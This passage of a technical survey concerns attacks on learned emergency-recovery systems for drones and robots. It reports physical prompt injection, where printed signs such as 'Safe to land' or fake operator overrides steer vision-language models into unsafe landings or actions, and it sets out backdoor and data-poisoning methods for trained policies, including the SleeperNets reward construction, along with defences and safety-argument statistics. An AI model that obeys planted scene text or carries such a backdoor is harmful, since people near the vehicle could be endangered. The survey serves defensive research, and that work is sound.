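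3. Conventional software uses LiDAR to convert the centre of the best crop into a position, and the drone flies there.
4. The language model looks at a close-up and either confirms the site or rejects it, which starts a new round.

None of the tests involved an attacker. With GPT-5 as its model, the system landed safely every time in two prepared scenes, each with a clear roof and a cluttered one. From 20 starting points spread across the city, it landed safely 15 times. It chose cluttered roofs twice and highways twice. In the remaining run, it misidentified pipes as birds, rejected a clear roof and reached the limit of ten rounds, which forced a landing.

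GPT-5 took 26 seconds per answer on average. A round needs two answers and safe landings took about 2.2 rounds, so the drone would spend nearly two minutes waiting for the model. After GPS spoofing, it would have to hold its position without GPS for that long. With the velocity error of 0.2 metres per second from the earlier example, it would drift about 23 metres. The simulated drone had GPS throughout, so the tests didn't include this drift.

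Ortiz and colleagues assume that the camera, LiDAR, actuators and their own pipeline are trustworthy during recovery, and they leave adversarial tests to future work. But a trustworthy camera does not protect against a misleading sign on a roof, because it records the sign accurately.

### Signs that redirect a landing

A language model can treat writing in an image as an instruction or as evidence. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) calls attacks that use such writing "indirect injection", as opposed to "direct injection", where the attacker tampers with the task description.

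Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked the landing decision this way in *CHAI*, a paper from largely the same group. The drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. The attacker can query the same language model beforehand and knows its standing instructions, but has no access to its parameters or to the drone. The attacker also doesn't know exactly which image the drone will take, so one sign has to work from many viewpoints.

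The attack uses another language model to propose short phrases, then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that most often makes the target choose the wrong roof. The table gives the share of wrong choices on simulated aerial images.

| Target model | Images | No sign | Optimised sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used to design the sign | 0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | New | 0% | 71.4% |
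| InternVL2.5 8B | Used to design the sign | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | New | 21.9% | 52.2% |

The attack's wording mattered most. GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 25.5% of cases when the phrases came from the new search and the colours were plain, but in only 6.3% when the phrase came from an older attack, even with optimised colours. A conventional adversarial patch, a printed pattern without words, did much worse against a third model. It worked in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%.

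The team then tested the landing task in a flight simulator with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The explanation the model generated was that this roof had a clear indication of being safe, while the empty one had none. The published exchange contains only one left-or-right question, so a confirmation step like the one in the GPT-5 pipeline might have prevented some of these landings.

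This attack directly targets a recovery decision, but it has so far been shown only in simulation. The nearest physical test used a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. Printed signs made GPT-4o order the car forward in 88% to 93% of photographs, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision but still followed the sign. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models may be less vulnerable.

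An attacker may not need to know the model's instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose and placed their text without knowing what the user would ask. They report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle, for tasks such as navigation and answering questions about a scene.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) showed three models photographs of a table with a printed note on it and asked them to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. Notes that merely labelled the scene, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. Notes presented as authoritative, such as a safety protocol or an operator's override, worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. In the landing experiments,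 by contrast, the label "Safe to land" diverted nearly every simulated flight. The results probably differ because the sorting command already named the right basket or gave a rule for finding it, whereas a landing drone's whole task is to choose the destination.

Samarakoon and colleagues also mention a 2025 attack by Jones and colleagues on models that output a robot's movements directly. The attack gave the attacker complete control of the robot. The landing pipeline is less exposed, since its model can only pick and approve a site.

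An attacker could also use objects to change the ranking. If the model rejects a clear roof because it mistakes pipes for birds, an attacker could put plastic birds on the good roofs and leave the bad one alone. Nobody appears to have tested this. The attacker would need access to several roofs, whereas placing a sign requires access to only one.

### Reachable targets and safe targets

The verifier in the original proposal is supposed to certify that a target is both feasible and safe. The proposal gives no formula, but the two conditions could be written as

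$$T(\theta) \cap \mathcal{R} \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad T(\theta) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of states that the drone can reach in time and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states that are actually safe.

Engineers can calculate $\mathcal{R}$ from the drone's dynamics, battery and estimated state, much as existing recovery controllers do. $\mathcal{S}$ depends on facts that are not in the equations of motion and don't affect $\mathcal{R}$, such as whether people are standing on the roof or whether it can bear the drone's weight.

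A better controller can't make up for a wrong target. In tests by Ortiz and colleagues, the movement software stopped the vehicle an average of about a metre from the intended point, and it would be just as accurate if that point were above a crowd.

A safe target can also become unsafe before the drone reaches it. In one of the city runs, the model chose an empty stretch of highway, and a car appeared while the drone was on its way. The confirmation step detected the car, so checking the target again is useful even without an attack. The drone then returned to the same highway several times and eventually landed on it.

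### Voting over masked inputs

The proposed defence against manipulated inputs is a form of randomised smoothing. It divides the input's tokens, the small pieces of text or image that the model processes, into separate groups. The model answers once for each group, with all other tokens masked, and the defence puts the answers to a vote.

Suppose the first-choice roof gets $n_1$ votes without an attack and the runner-up gets $n_2$. If the attacker's sign reaches $m$ groups, it can switch at most $m$ votes, so the choice can't change as long as

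$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

With nine groups and a vote of eight to one, the choice survives a sign that reaches three of them.

Images are more difficult because a sign covers many tokens. If the model cuts the picture into 576 patches, a sign that takes up 5.5% of it covers about 32. If patches are assigned to groups at random, these 32 could land in 32 different groups, so even a unanimous vote would need at least 65 groups to be safe. Each group would then contain about nine patches, which is hardly enough to recognise a roof, let alone the people on it. Keeping neighbouring patches together would confine the sign to fewer groups, but some groups would then show only one of the roofs that the model has to compare.

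The proposal also averages the answers after the vote. This is harmless if they are all points on the same roof, but the average of points on two roofs may be in the street between them, so the vote has to select one roof first. Smoothing only keeps the answer stable, so if the model chooses a highway when nobody is attacking, smoothing will preserve that choice too.

### Checks that don't rely on the sign

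Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences on their sorting task. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

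The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but the published prompts of the GPT-5 landing pipeline don't include one. The second call will probably help less with landing than with sorting. In the sorting task, the checker compares the plan with a command that the note contradicts, but "Safe to land" doesn't contradict an order to find a safe roof. The pipeline's confirmation step is a second call of this kind. The model gets a closer view of the site, where the sign may be easier to read, and the prompt tells it to refuse only on clear evidence of danger.

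Covering the text worked perfectly, but it was tested on plainly printed notes in a fixed position. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for lettering that the text detector misses and the language model can still read. Burbano and colleagues object to text filters because robots sometimes need to read signs, such as those that road workers hold up to direct traffic. A drone looking for an empty roof has less need to read signs, although a filter would hide helipad markings and warnings from it. A compromise would be to let writing rule a site out but never count in its favour. An attacker who controls one roof could then only make the drone less likely to choose it.

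*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that keeps the text and compares it with the rest of the image. In a repeat of the landing attack, the defence detected the people on the roof, classified the sign as misleading and chose a safe site. The defence depends on the model detecting the danger, and InternVL2.5 sometimes chose the crowded roof even without a sign.

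Other sources of information would make the check more independent. The GPT-5 pipeline already has LiDAR but uses it only to locate the chosen site. A printed sign doesn't alter LiDAR distances, so LiDAR could also be used to reject a roof covered in debris. It would be less useful for rejecting a highway, which is flat, but map data could help there. In *Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine camera images with records of what is located where, and report that this identifies risks better than geometry alone. They designed the framework for ordinary hazards, not for attackers.

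None of these checks would stop an attacker who wants to capture the drone and owns an empty, flat roof, because the roof passes every physical test and the sign on it is accurate. One remedy is to restrict the model's choice. Ortiz and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues in which the model can select only from regions defined in advance. A sign might still lead the model to the worst region on the list, but not to an unlisted roof. The drawback is that the list may be out of date when the drone needs it.

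## Tampering with the training data, the model or the computer it runs on

An attacker with deeper access can corrupt a recovery component's training data, its stored parameters or the computer that runs it, rather than mislead the component with false signals or signs. Threat models for learned recovery modules, including those for PID-Piper and SpecGuard, usually exclude such attacks.

### Why faults stay hidden in a standby module

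A drone's ordinary controller runs hundreds of times per second, so a serious fault in it usually shows on the first flight. A standby recovery module may go months without issuing a command, and its faults come to light only in tests. Suppose a module fails with probability $p$ each time it takes over. It then passes 20 tests in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

which is still above 5% when $p$ is 13%. SpecGuard's rover recovered in all 20 of its real missions, but that result alone can't rule out a module that fails one time in eight. Deliberate tampering is harder still to find, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, however many ordinary tests the module goes through.

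Running the recovery module all the time, without giving it control, would expose some faults. PID-Piper already runs its network this way, but on the assumption that the network is more reliable than the PID controller. If a corrupted network began to disagree with a healthy PID controller, the alarm would trigger a switch to the corrupted network.

Attackers have targeted standby protection in practice. In 2017, intruders planted malware now called Triton in the safety system of a refinery outside the United States. Such a system does nothing unless conditions become dangerous, when it shuts the plant down. According to the US Department of Justice, which unsealed an indictment in 2022, the attackers designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The department says the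 group also tried and failed in 2018 to break into the computers of a US company with similar refineries.

The refinery's safety controllers followed programmed rules, so the case is evidence of what attackers target but offers little evidence of how a trained module would fail. Without the accidental fault, the intrusion might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed its safety system.

### Poisoned recordings

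Many learned controllers start from a recording of commands and the outputs that followed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, worked out how an attacker could alter such a recording to do the most harm. They mainly attacked virtual reference feedback tuning, which computes a controller directly from the recording, without a model of the system. The engineer specifies how the finished system should respond to a target. For each recorded output, the method calculates the target that would have produced it if the system had responded as specified, and uses that target to calculate the error the controller would have received. It then fits the controller to produce the recorded command when given that error.

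The attacker can read and alter the whole recording and knows the fitting method, but doesn't know the system's equations. Let $u$ and $y$ be the recorded commands and outputs, and $u'$ and $y'$ the altered ones. The attacker solves

$$\max_{u',\,y'}\ \mathcal{A}\bigl(K(u',y')\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(u',y') = \arg\min_K \mathcal{L}(u',y',K), \quad \|u'-u\| \le \delta_u, \quad \|y'-y\| \le \delta_y$$

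Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the fitting error that the engineer minimises, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how badly the resulting controller fits the original, clean recording. The problem has two levels because the attacker has to predict how each change will affect the controller that the engineer's method produces.

Russo and Proutiere tried this on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control. The attacker could alter any of the 512 samples in the recording, but the total size of the changes was limited. The table shows how often the fitted controller made the system unstable across 512 simulations, when the recorded commands were random.

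| Change to commands | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise of up to 20% in the commands did little harm, so the damage came from which changes the attacker chose, not from their size. The attacker was trying only to worsen the fit, and the instability was a side effect. An attack aimed directly at instability might need smaller changes.

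The top row matters for recovery because an attacker who can falsify sensors during data collection, but can't touch the log of commands, can change only the outputs. In the full set of tests with random commands, changes to the outputs alone destabilised at most 0.2% of systems. Russo and Proutiere therefore suggest a strict integrity check on the recorded commands. This is useful advice, but the tests stopped at output changes of 5.7%, and a GPS spoofer can cause much larger errors.

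Russo and Proutiere's mathematics also suggests that richer recordings should help the defender, because a change of a given size shifts the controller's parameters less when the commands vary enough to bring out all of the system's behaviour. In the experiments, however, the random commands led to more instability than a single short pulse, for which the worst case was 47.1%. The researchers do not explain why. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) reports that subtle changes to the data made a controller for a simulated copy of a real building perform significantly worse.

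The controllers for the transmission had six adjustable parameters and no neural network. An unstable controller is also easy to detect. The fault would show at once in a controller in regular use, and a standby controller would fail its first test. An attacker who wants to damage a recovery module needs the damaged module to pass its tests.

### Backdoors in trained policies

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, describe what they believe were the first backdoors planted in reinforcement-learning policies during training. The policies played six Atari video games, and the trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. Whenever the attacker added the patch to a training image, the policy received a reward of 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other.

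Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The stronger one runs the training as a paid service and can change the policy's observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one supplies a tampered training environment and can change only observations and rewards. Both could plant a backdoor. For attacks that aimed at one particular action, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough. The policies then played as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, and badly afterwards. Existing defences, designed for image classifiers, didn't work on these policies.

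A fixed reward has a weakness from the attacker's point of view. A policy learns to value an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value $\gamma V(s')$ of the state $s'$ it leads to. If some other action leads to a future worth 10, it is worth 9 even after the penalty of 1, and the policy has no reason to choose the attacker's action for a reward of 1. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, remove this weakness by subtracting the future from the reward. When the trigger is present, the policy receives

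$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^+$ is the attacker's action and the first term is 1 if the policy chooses it and 0 otherwise. Adding the value of the next state gives

$$r' + \gamma V(s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$$

so the attacker's action is worth 1 and every other action is worth nothing, whatever follows. A second correction, to the reward of the step before, keeps the trigger from affecting what the policy learns about normal states. The attacker doesn't know $V$ in advance but can wait until a training episode ends and estimate it from the rewards that actually followed. This takes access to the machine on which the policy trains.

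Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six simulated tasks. The table shows the three closest to vehicle control. "Obeyed" is how often the policy chose the attacker's action when the trigger was present, and "reward kept" compares the poisoned policy's normal performance with that of an unpoisoned one. The version of TrojDRL in this comparison couldn't change the policy's actions during training.

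| Task | TrojDRL: obeyed | SleeperNets: obeyed | TrojDRL: reward kept | SleeperNets: reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | 57.2% | 100% | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| Robot car navigation | 86.7% | 100% | 81.3% | 96.5% |
| Car racing | 73.0% | 100% | 26.6% | 97.0% |

SleeperNets also reached 100% success on the other three tasks, two Atari games and a trading simulation. In the highway task, poisoning 0.25% of the observations was enough for a success rate above 95%. When the attacker poisoned data only while success was below 100%, the poisoned share fell to 0.001% in one of the games and 0.0006% in the trading task. The latter is six observations in a million, too few to find by looking through samples of the training data.

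The method should also work on SpecGuard and ARMOR because they too learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator, although these experiments didn't include a recovery policy. A backdoor that made SpecGuard's policy choose a small downward movement at every step would fly the drone into the ground without any single command looking strange.

A backdoor in SpecGuard's policy would need a trigger other than an image patch, because the policy receives no images. A spoofer might produce an unusual combination of readings to act as the trigger, but state reconstruction could remove it before it reached the policy. Location would be a more reliable trigger. If the backdoor responded to a certain range of coordinates, the attacker would only have to force the drone into recovery there, and operators who never tested recovery at that location would not find the fault in testing.

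Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for outliers among the rewards as a possible defence, because their attack can require very large changes to them. They also recommend isolated training systems. Retraining on a trusted machine is practical for a small policy (SpecGuard's standby version took about five hours), but it doesn't help if the attack is in the simulator, as with the weaker attacker in TrojDRL.

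### Models that keep learning in service

If a model updates itself during operation, an attacker can corrupt its training without access to the training computer. The inertial network in *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0*, for example, keeps learning from the robot's camera and lidar until they fail. An attacker who corrupts the camera's input early in the mission would teach the network a wrong relation between acceleration and movement.

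Suppose each update moves the network's speed estimate 1% of the way towards the camera's. If an attacker makes the camera's estimate 10% too high, the network's will be about 6% too high after 100 updates. The two estimates would move closer together, which would look like successful learning. If the drone then lost its camera and flew 100 metres, it would calculate that it had flown about 106. The update rule in this example is invented, and the size of the effect in a real system would depend on how the network weighs new data.

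If the system kept the factory version of the model, it could restore that version after an attack, but it would lose whatever the network had correctly learned about a new payload or a worn motor. Restoring a more recent version requires knowing when the false data began, which is also a problem when restoring stored states.

### Replacing hijacked firmware with a learned copy

An attacker who controls the autopilot's software can bypass even a perfectly trained policy. Autopilots are mostly written in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who sends an overlong message may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and redirect the program. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) uses learned components to recover from such attacks. DeLorean, PID-Piper and SpecGuard, which Pattabiraman also worked on, deal with false sensor readings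 instead.

Chameleon can replace many parts of the firmware, not only the flight controller. Before deployment, it divides the code by task into 12 to 26 compartments, depending on the vehicle. An automatic analysis finds the functions that pass data into and out of each compartment and the variables that these functions read and write. The vehicle then flies more than 100 missions without attacks while software records those variables and the vehicle's state, including its position and speed, ten times per second.

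Chameleon uses these recordings to train a separate recurrent network for each compartment. Each network predicts its compartment's next outputs from a short history of inputs and state variables. A network takes up about 220 kilobytes of storage, and a vehicle's whole set takes up at most 5.5 megabytes.

During flight, a monitor checks that the program's jumps and memory writes follow the paths its source code allows. If one doesn't, the monitor identifies the compartment responsible, isolates it and loads its copy from storage. From then on, the monitor sends the compartment's inputs to the copy and passes the copy's outputs to the rest of the firmware. The same exploit is unlikely to work on the copy, because the copy accepts only a fixed number of numerical values, so the attacker can't choose the message length.

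On average, the copies reproduced 96% of the variation in the original outputs, but even small errors can matter in navigation because they can accumulate. On the hardest mission, the copy's speed was off by an average of 0.58 metres per second, which is small for a vehicle whose velocity ranged up to 30 metres per second. If the error always pointed the same way, it would add up to a position error of 10 metres in about 17 seconds.

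In practice, the errors must have partly cancelled. Salehi and Pattabiraman swapped in copies during ten simulated missions without an attack, and the vehicles ended 5.4 metres from their destinations on average and 8.9 metres at worst. They then put a memory flaw into a function that handles user input and attacked it in five missions, flying each mission five times:

| Response to the attack | Average distance from destination | Range across missions |
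|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5.1–9.6 m |
| Default values in place of the compartment's outputs | 48.2 m | 29.2–69.3 m |
| None | 271 m | 26.9–380.3 m |

All five missions count as recovered under the 10-metre limit, but all would have failed under the 5-metre limit used for SpecGuard and ARMOR. The default values come from Gecko, an earlier system that can also switch to a hand-written version of the compartment. Gecko's public code lacks that option, so the comparison shows that a learned copy works better than constant values, but not that it works better than a simple backup written by an engineer.

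The team measured recovery under attack only in simulation. They confirmed on a real rover that an attacker could hijack the firmware. On three real vehicles, they measured the overhead as 8.5% more processor time and about 9% of the onboard memory.

A false alarm does little damage here because it causes the same swap as in the ten missions without an attack. An attacker who deliberately set off the monitor would push the vehicle only a few metres off target.

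Chameleon assumes that nobody has tampered with the training, the stored copies, the monitor, the privileged software or the hardware, and that the monitor detects the attack. It excludes attackers with physical access or full administrator rights, and attacks that alter data without redirecting the program. Salehi and Pattabiraman accept that corrupted inputs could make a copy perform worse, but they expect only slight damage to the mission and don't test this. They leave attacks on the networks themselves to a separate line of research. Chameleon therefore makes the same assumption about its learned parts that Lu and colleagues criticised in earlier recovery work.

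The hidden-fault problem is also larger here, because a drone with Chameleon carries as many as 26 networks, most of which will probably never run outside a test. Checking a digital signature before loading a network would reveal whether someone had altered it in storage, but not whether it had learned from poisoned recordings, because the manufacturer would have signed that network too.

### A protected area on the processor

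Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a separate area of memory that ordinary programs can enter only through approved functions. It can protect code even from other software on the same chip. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses one to guard a check on the controller. The controller stays outside the environment, which holds the controller's inputs and parameters, a validator for its outputs, and the rule for what to do when the validator finds a problem.

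The validator checks that the controller delivers its result on time and that the system is approaching its target as it should. For a stable linear control loop, engineers can calculate in advance how quickly the error must shrink. CyFence requires the controlled quantity to stay within

$$\text{target} \pm e^{-\omega \xi t}$$

where $\omega$ and $\xi$ describe the loop's speed and damping. The band narrows with time, so a persistent deviation eventually crosses it.

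Longari and colleagues simulated a car's anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels' slip near a target of 0.12. Their attacker changed this target. Once CyFence detected the change, it switched to a second, unmodified controller. The table gives the distance the car needed to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second.

| Target slip | Time to detection | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence |
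|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.9 m | 62.9 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.6 m | 63.6 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.9 m | 64.2 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.7 m | 63.9 m |

The attack that took longest to detect did almost no harm, so the delay mattered little. With the drone failsafe in the tests by Erba and colleagues, by contrast, the drone crashed even after quick detection. On a development board, the check took between 27 and 502 microseconds, depending on how the code computed the exponential. The brake controller has 5,000 microseconds for each cycle.

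Putting a learned recovery policy inside the protected area would keep an attacker from changing its parameters. Longari and colleagues advise against moving a whole controller there, especially a learned one. The protected code should be simple enough to verify, and every update to it would give an attacker another way in. A policy outside the area would depend on the validator, whose bounds come from the theory of linear loops with known stability. That theory doesn't provide bounds for a neural network, so someone would have to find others.

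### Restarting from a clean copy

A system can also remove an attacker without ever detecting one, by reloading its software so often that no intrusion lasts long enough to matter. Romagnoli, Griffioen and colleagues, in *Software Rejuvenation Under Persistent Attacks in Constrained Environments*, presented a version of this in 2020. It belongs to the same family as the Simplex designs that reboot the main controller. Their system moves through three modes:

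1. In mission control, the system is connected to the network and does its work. An attacker can get in.
2. In software refresh, it disconnects and reloads the controller from a trusted copy, while the actuators keep carrying out the last command.
3. In secure control, it stays disconnected while the clean controller brings it back towards its target. It reconnects when it is close enough.

Romagnoli and colleagues assume that an attack needs a short time $T_\Delta$ after each connection to take effect. The attacker may therefore control the actuators for up to

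$$T_{UC} = T_{MC} - T_\Delta + T_{SR}$$

where $T_{MC}$ is the time in mission control and $T_{SR}$ the time for the refresh. The designer chooses $T_{MC}$ so that even the worst commands can't take the system out of its safe region.

Suppose a drone hovers for 1 second in mission control, an attack takes 0.2 seconds to start and a refresh takes 0.1 seconds. The attacker then has 0.9 seconds. If the drone can accelerate at 5 m/s², it moves about 2 metres in that time and reaches 4.5 m/s. Braking at the same rate takes another 2 metres, so the drone needs about 4 metres of clear space in every direction.

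Close to the ground or a wall, there isn't that much space. Romagnoli and colleagues therefore add a recovery mode in which the system stays connected only for the time $T_\Delta$, long enough to receive a new target but too short for an attack to take effect. They illustrate it with a simulated drone that lands while an attacker keeps trying to get in. Without this mode, a persistent attacker could leave the drone safe but stuck, repeatedly returning to the same point and never accepting the next one. The attacker can still send false targets, and the system will follow them if they pass its safety checks.

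Restarting a learned recovery module from a trusted copy would undo any changes an attacker had made to its parameters in memory. It would also erase anything the module had learned since the copy was made. If the trusted copy contains a backdoor, every restart reloads it.

### False data in an intact model

The three defences cover different attacks, and their gaps overlap in one place:

| Attack | Chameleon | CyFence | Periodic restart |
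|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked controller code | Replaces the affected part once the monitor detects the attack | Switches controllers if the system leaves its bounds | Removes the attacker's changes at the next refresh |
| Altered model parameters | Assumes the copies are intact | Protects parameters kept in the secure area | Restores the original parameters |
| Poisoned training or a backdoor | Assumes clean training | Reacts only if the system leaves its bounds | Restores the poisoned model |
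| False sensor data | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The last row follows because protecting the platform ensures that the recovery policy is the one the designers installed, but the policy still acts on whatever state estimate it receives.

If a drone's GPS reading is 20 metres off, Chameleon's monitor detects no forbidden jump or memory write, because the program is working as written. CyFence's validator compares the system's response with its target using the same false reading. After a restart, the clean controller reads the false position from the GPS again. The designers acknowledge this limit. Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude sensor spoofing, Longari and colleagues treat sensor data that arrives over a network as trusted, and Romagnoli and colleagues assume that the sensors supply the state right after each refresh.

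Systems that recover from sensor attacks don't help when someone has hijacked the software, as Salehi and Pattabiraman note, so a vehicle would need protection against both. An attacker could try to exploit this combination by starting with a memory attack that Chameleon detects, which would bring a learned copy into use, and then targeting that copy with false readings. The copy learned only from missions without attacks, and its designers haven't measured how it responds to falsified inputs.

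## What a safety argument can assume about recovery

Before a drone with a learned recovery module goes into service, its developer has to argue that it is safe enough. A safety argument splits this claim into smaller ones, such as that the detector notices attacks and the module recovers from them, and supports each with a proof or test results. Even if every result is correct, the argument can fail when the developer combines them, because an attacker decides which cases occur.

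### Multiplying detection by recovery

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and a recovery module succeeds in 92% of cases, roughly SpecGuard's rate in its own tests. If every undetected attack does harm, the share of attacks that the drone survives is

$$P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{recovered} \mid \text{detected}) = 0.95 \times 0.92 = 0.874$$

The bar means "given that", so the 92% has to be the recovery rate for the attacks this detector catches, with recovery starting when it catches them. Tests often measure recovery under other conditions. In the Learn-to-Respond experiments, for example, recovery started a short, fixed time after the attack, so a success rate from such tests would be too optimistic for a detector that takes 15 seconds.

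The 92% might instead be the share of all attacks that the module could handle if it got an alarm. Then the drone survives between 87% and 92% of attacks, depending on how much the detector's failures overlap with the module's. Because this range is narrow, wrongly assuming independence would cause little error here on a fixed list of attacks.

It does far more damage when the attacker picks from the list. Take 1,000 invented attacks, of which 200 are slow:

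| Type of attack | Attacks | Detected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 800 | 800 | 784 |
| Slow | 200 | 150 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 874 |

The totals are still 95%, 92% and 87.4%, but an attacker who uses only slow attacks faces a protection rate of 45%. Slow attacks are a plausible weak point because they delay the alarm and contaminate more of the stored data. A safety argument therefore needs a separate rate for each class of attack and should rely on the lowest.

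### Failures with a shared cause

Developers add a backup because two layers seldom fail together. If each fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. Reliability engineers correct this figure with a beta factor, the share $\beta$ of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layer:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

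With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the result is about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so fixing the other faults in either layer would hardly reduce it.

Even this correction accounts only for accidental failures. In *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues noted that conventional fault protection generally assumes independent, non-malicious failures, and cited work that had bypassed it in power grids and chemical processes. An attacker will target the shared cause even if it rarely occurs by accident.

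Shared sensors are the most obvious way for one attack to affect both a recovery component and the controller it replaces. PID-Piper's network and the PID controller it replaces both receive position estimates affected by the spoofed GPS. Removing the spoofed sensor prevents this, but the diagnosis must first identify it correctly.

Training can also cause the main controller and the recovery policy to fail together. If both learned in the same simulator, an error in the simulator's wind model affects both, and a poisoned simulator could plant a backdoor in both. Agreement between two networks that learned from the same data is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

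In SpecGuard's tests on real vehicles, the recovery module ran as part of the autopilot's firmware, so an attacker who took over the firmware could have reached both the module and the autopilot. Running the module on a second processor or in a protected area would separate them, but both would still send commands to the same motors, and few drones carry a spare set. Some shared points of failure are unavoidable, and the safety argument has to include a list of them and what happens when each one fails.

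### What 300 successful tests show

Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance that a module with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests in a row, to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a recovery module passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1%. One failure in the 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that a module fails at most once in a thousand cases requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a million requires three million. Only a simulator can run that many tests, and any errors in the simulator carry over into every test. SpecGuard's policy had no collisions in 1,200 simulated missions, which puts the upper limit on its collision rate at 0.25% for missions and attacks like those in the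 test.

That last condition matters more than the number of tests. Shi and colleagues tested a walking policy that never fell in 1,000 standard push trials, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.3%. That limit holds for standard pushes but not for the trained attacker, which toppled the robot every time.

Random tests can also miss a weakness within their range. If one attack in 200 always defeats the module, 300 random tests have a 22% chance of missing it, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

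Some of the testing budget should therefore go to searching for new attacks instead of repeating known ones. If a trained attacker fails in 300 flights, those flights count as one failed search and are evidence that one strategy works badly. Developers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of failed searches, because the next attacker may search differently. They can only report how hard they searched: what the attacker could see and change, how long it trained, and how many times they started again from scratch.

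### Whether to trust the module

Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), assume that nobody has compromised the recovery controller. They reason that attackers have an incentive to manipulate sensors from outside, because this bypasses other security measures and leaves the controller and actuators intact. They say their method cannot respond if an attacker changes the recovery computation.

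It is reasonable to divide the defence of a system among different specialists, because every security argument has to start from something the attacker can't alter. A team that tried to defend the sensors, software, chips and training at once would probably never finish a proof. Other specialists already know how to protect memory and check software at start-up, and an attacker transmitting from outside the site usually can't rewrite the firmware.

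The opposing view is that recovery is itself part of the attack surface. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* criticises designs that switch to a networked fallback controller that is supposedly immune to attacks. It also avoids the assumption, made in some earlier work, that the system can shut out the attacker as soon as it detects the attack.

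The trusted-base assumption covers most of what matters for a conventional controller whose behaviour engineers have verified, but less for a learned module. It can reasonably cover the learned module's code and parameters if the developer shows how the system isolates them. It can't cover the sensor readings, stored states or training data, because an attacker may reach all of these without touching the installed module. Calling the module "trusted" means only that the safety argument depends on it, so including it in the trusted base is a reason to ask for more evidence about it.

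### Recovery before a deadline

Some methods limit the harm that a wrong recovery command can do by calculating which states the system could reach. The 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. It takes a stored state from before the attack and calculates the range of states the system could be in now.
2. It extends this range into the future until part of it becomes unsafe. The last step before that is the deadline.
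3. It uses linear programming to find commands that reach the target by the deadline and pass through no unsafe state on the way.

The calculation uses a linear model whose prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the real system at every step. The error after $k$ steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} |A|^j$$

where $|A|$ is the most by which the model can enlarge an error in one step. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $|A|$ is 1, the limit after 50 steps is 0.5. If $|A|$ is 1.1, it is 11.6.

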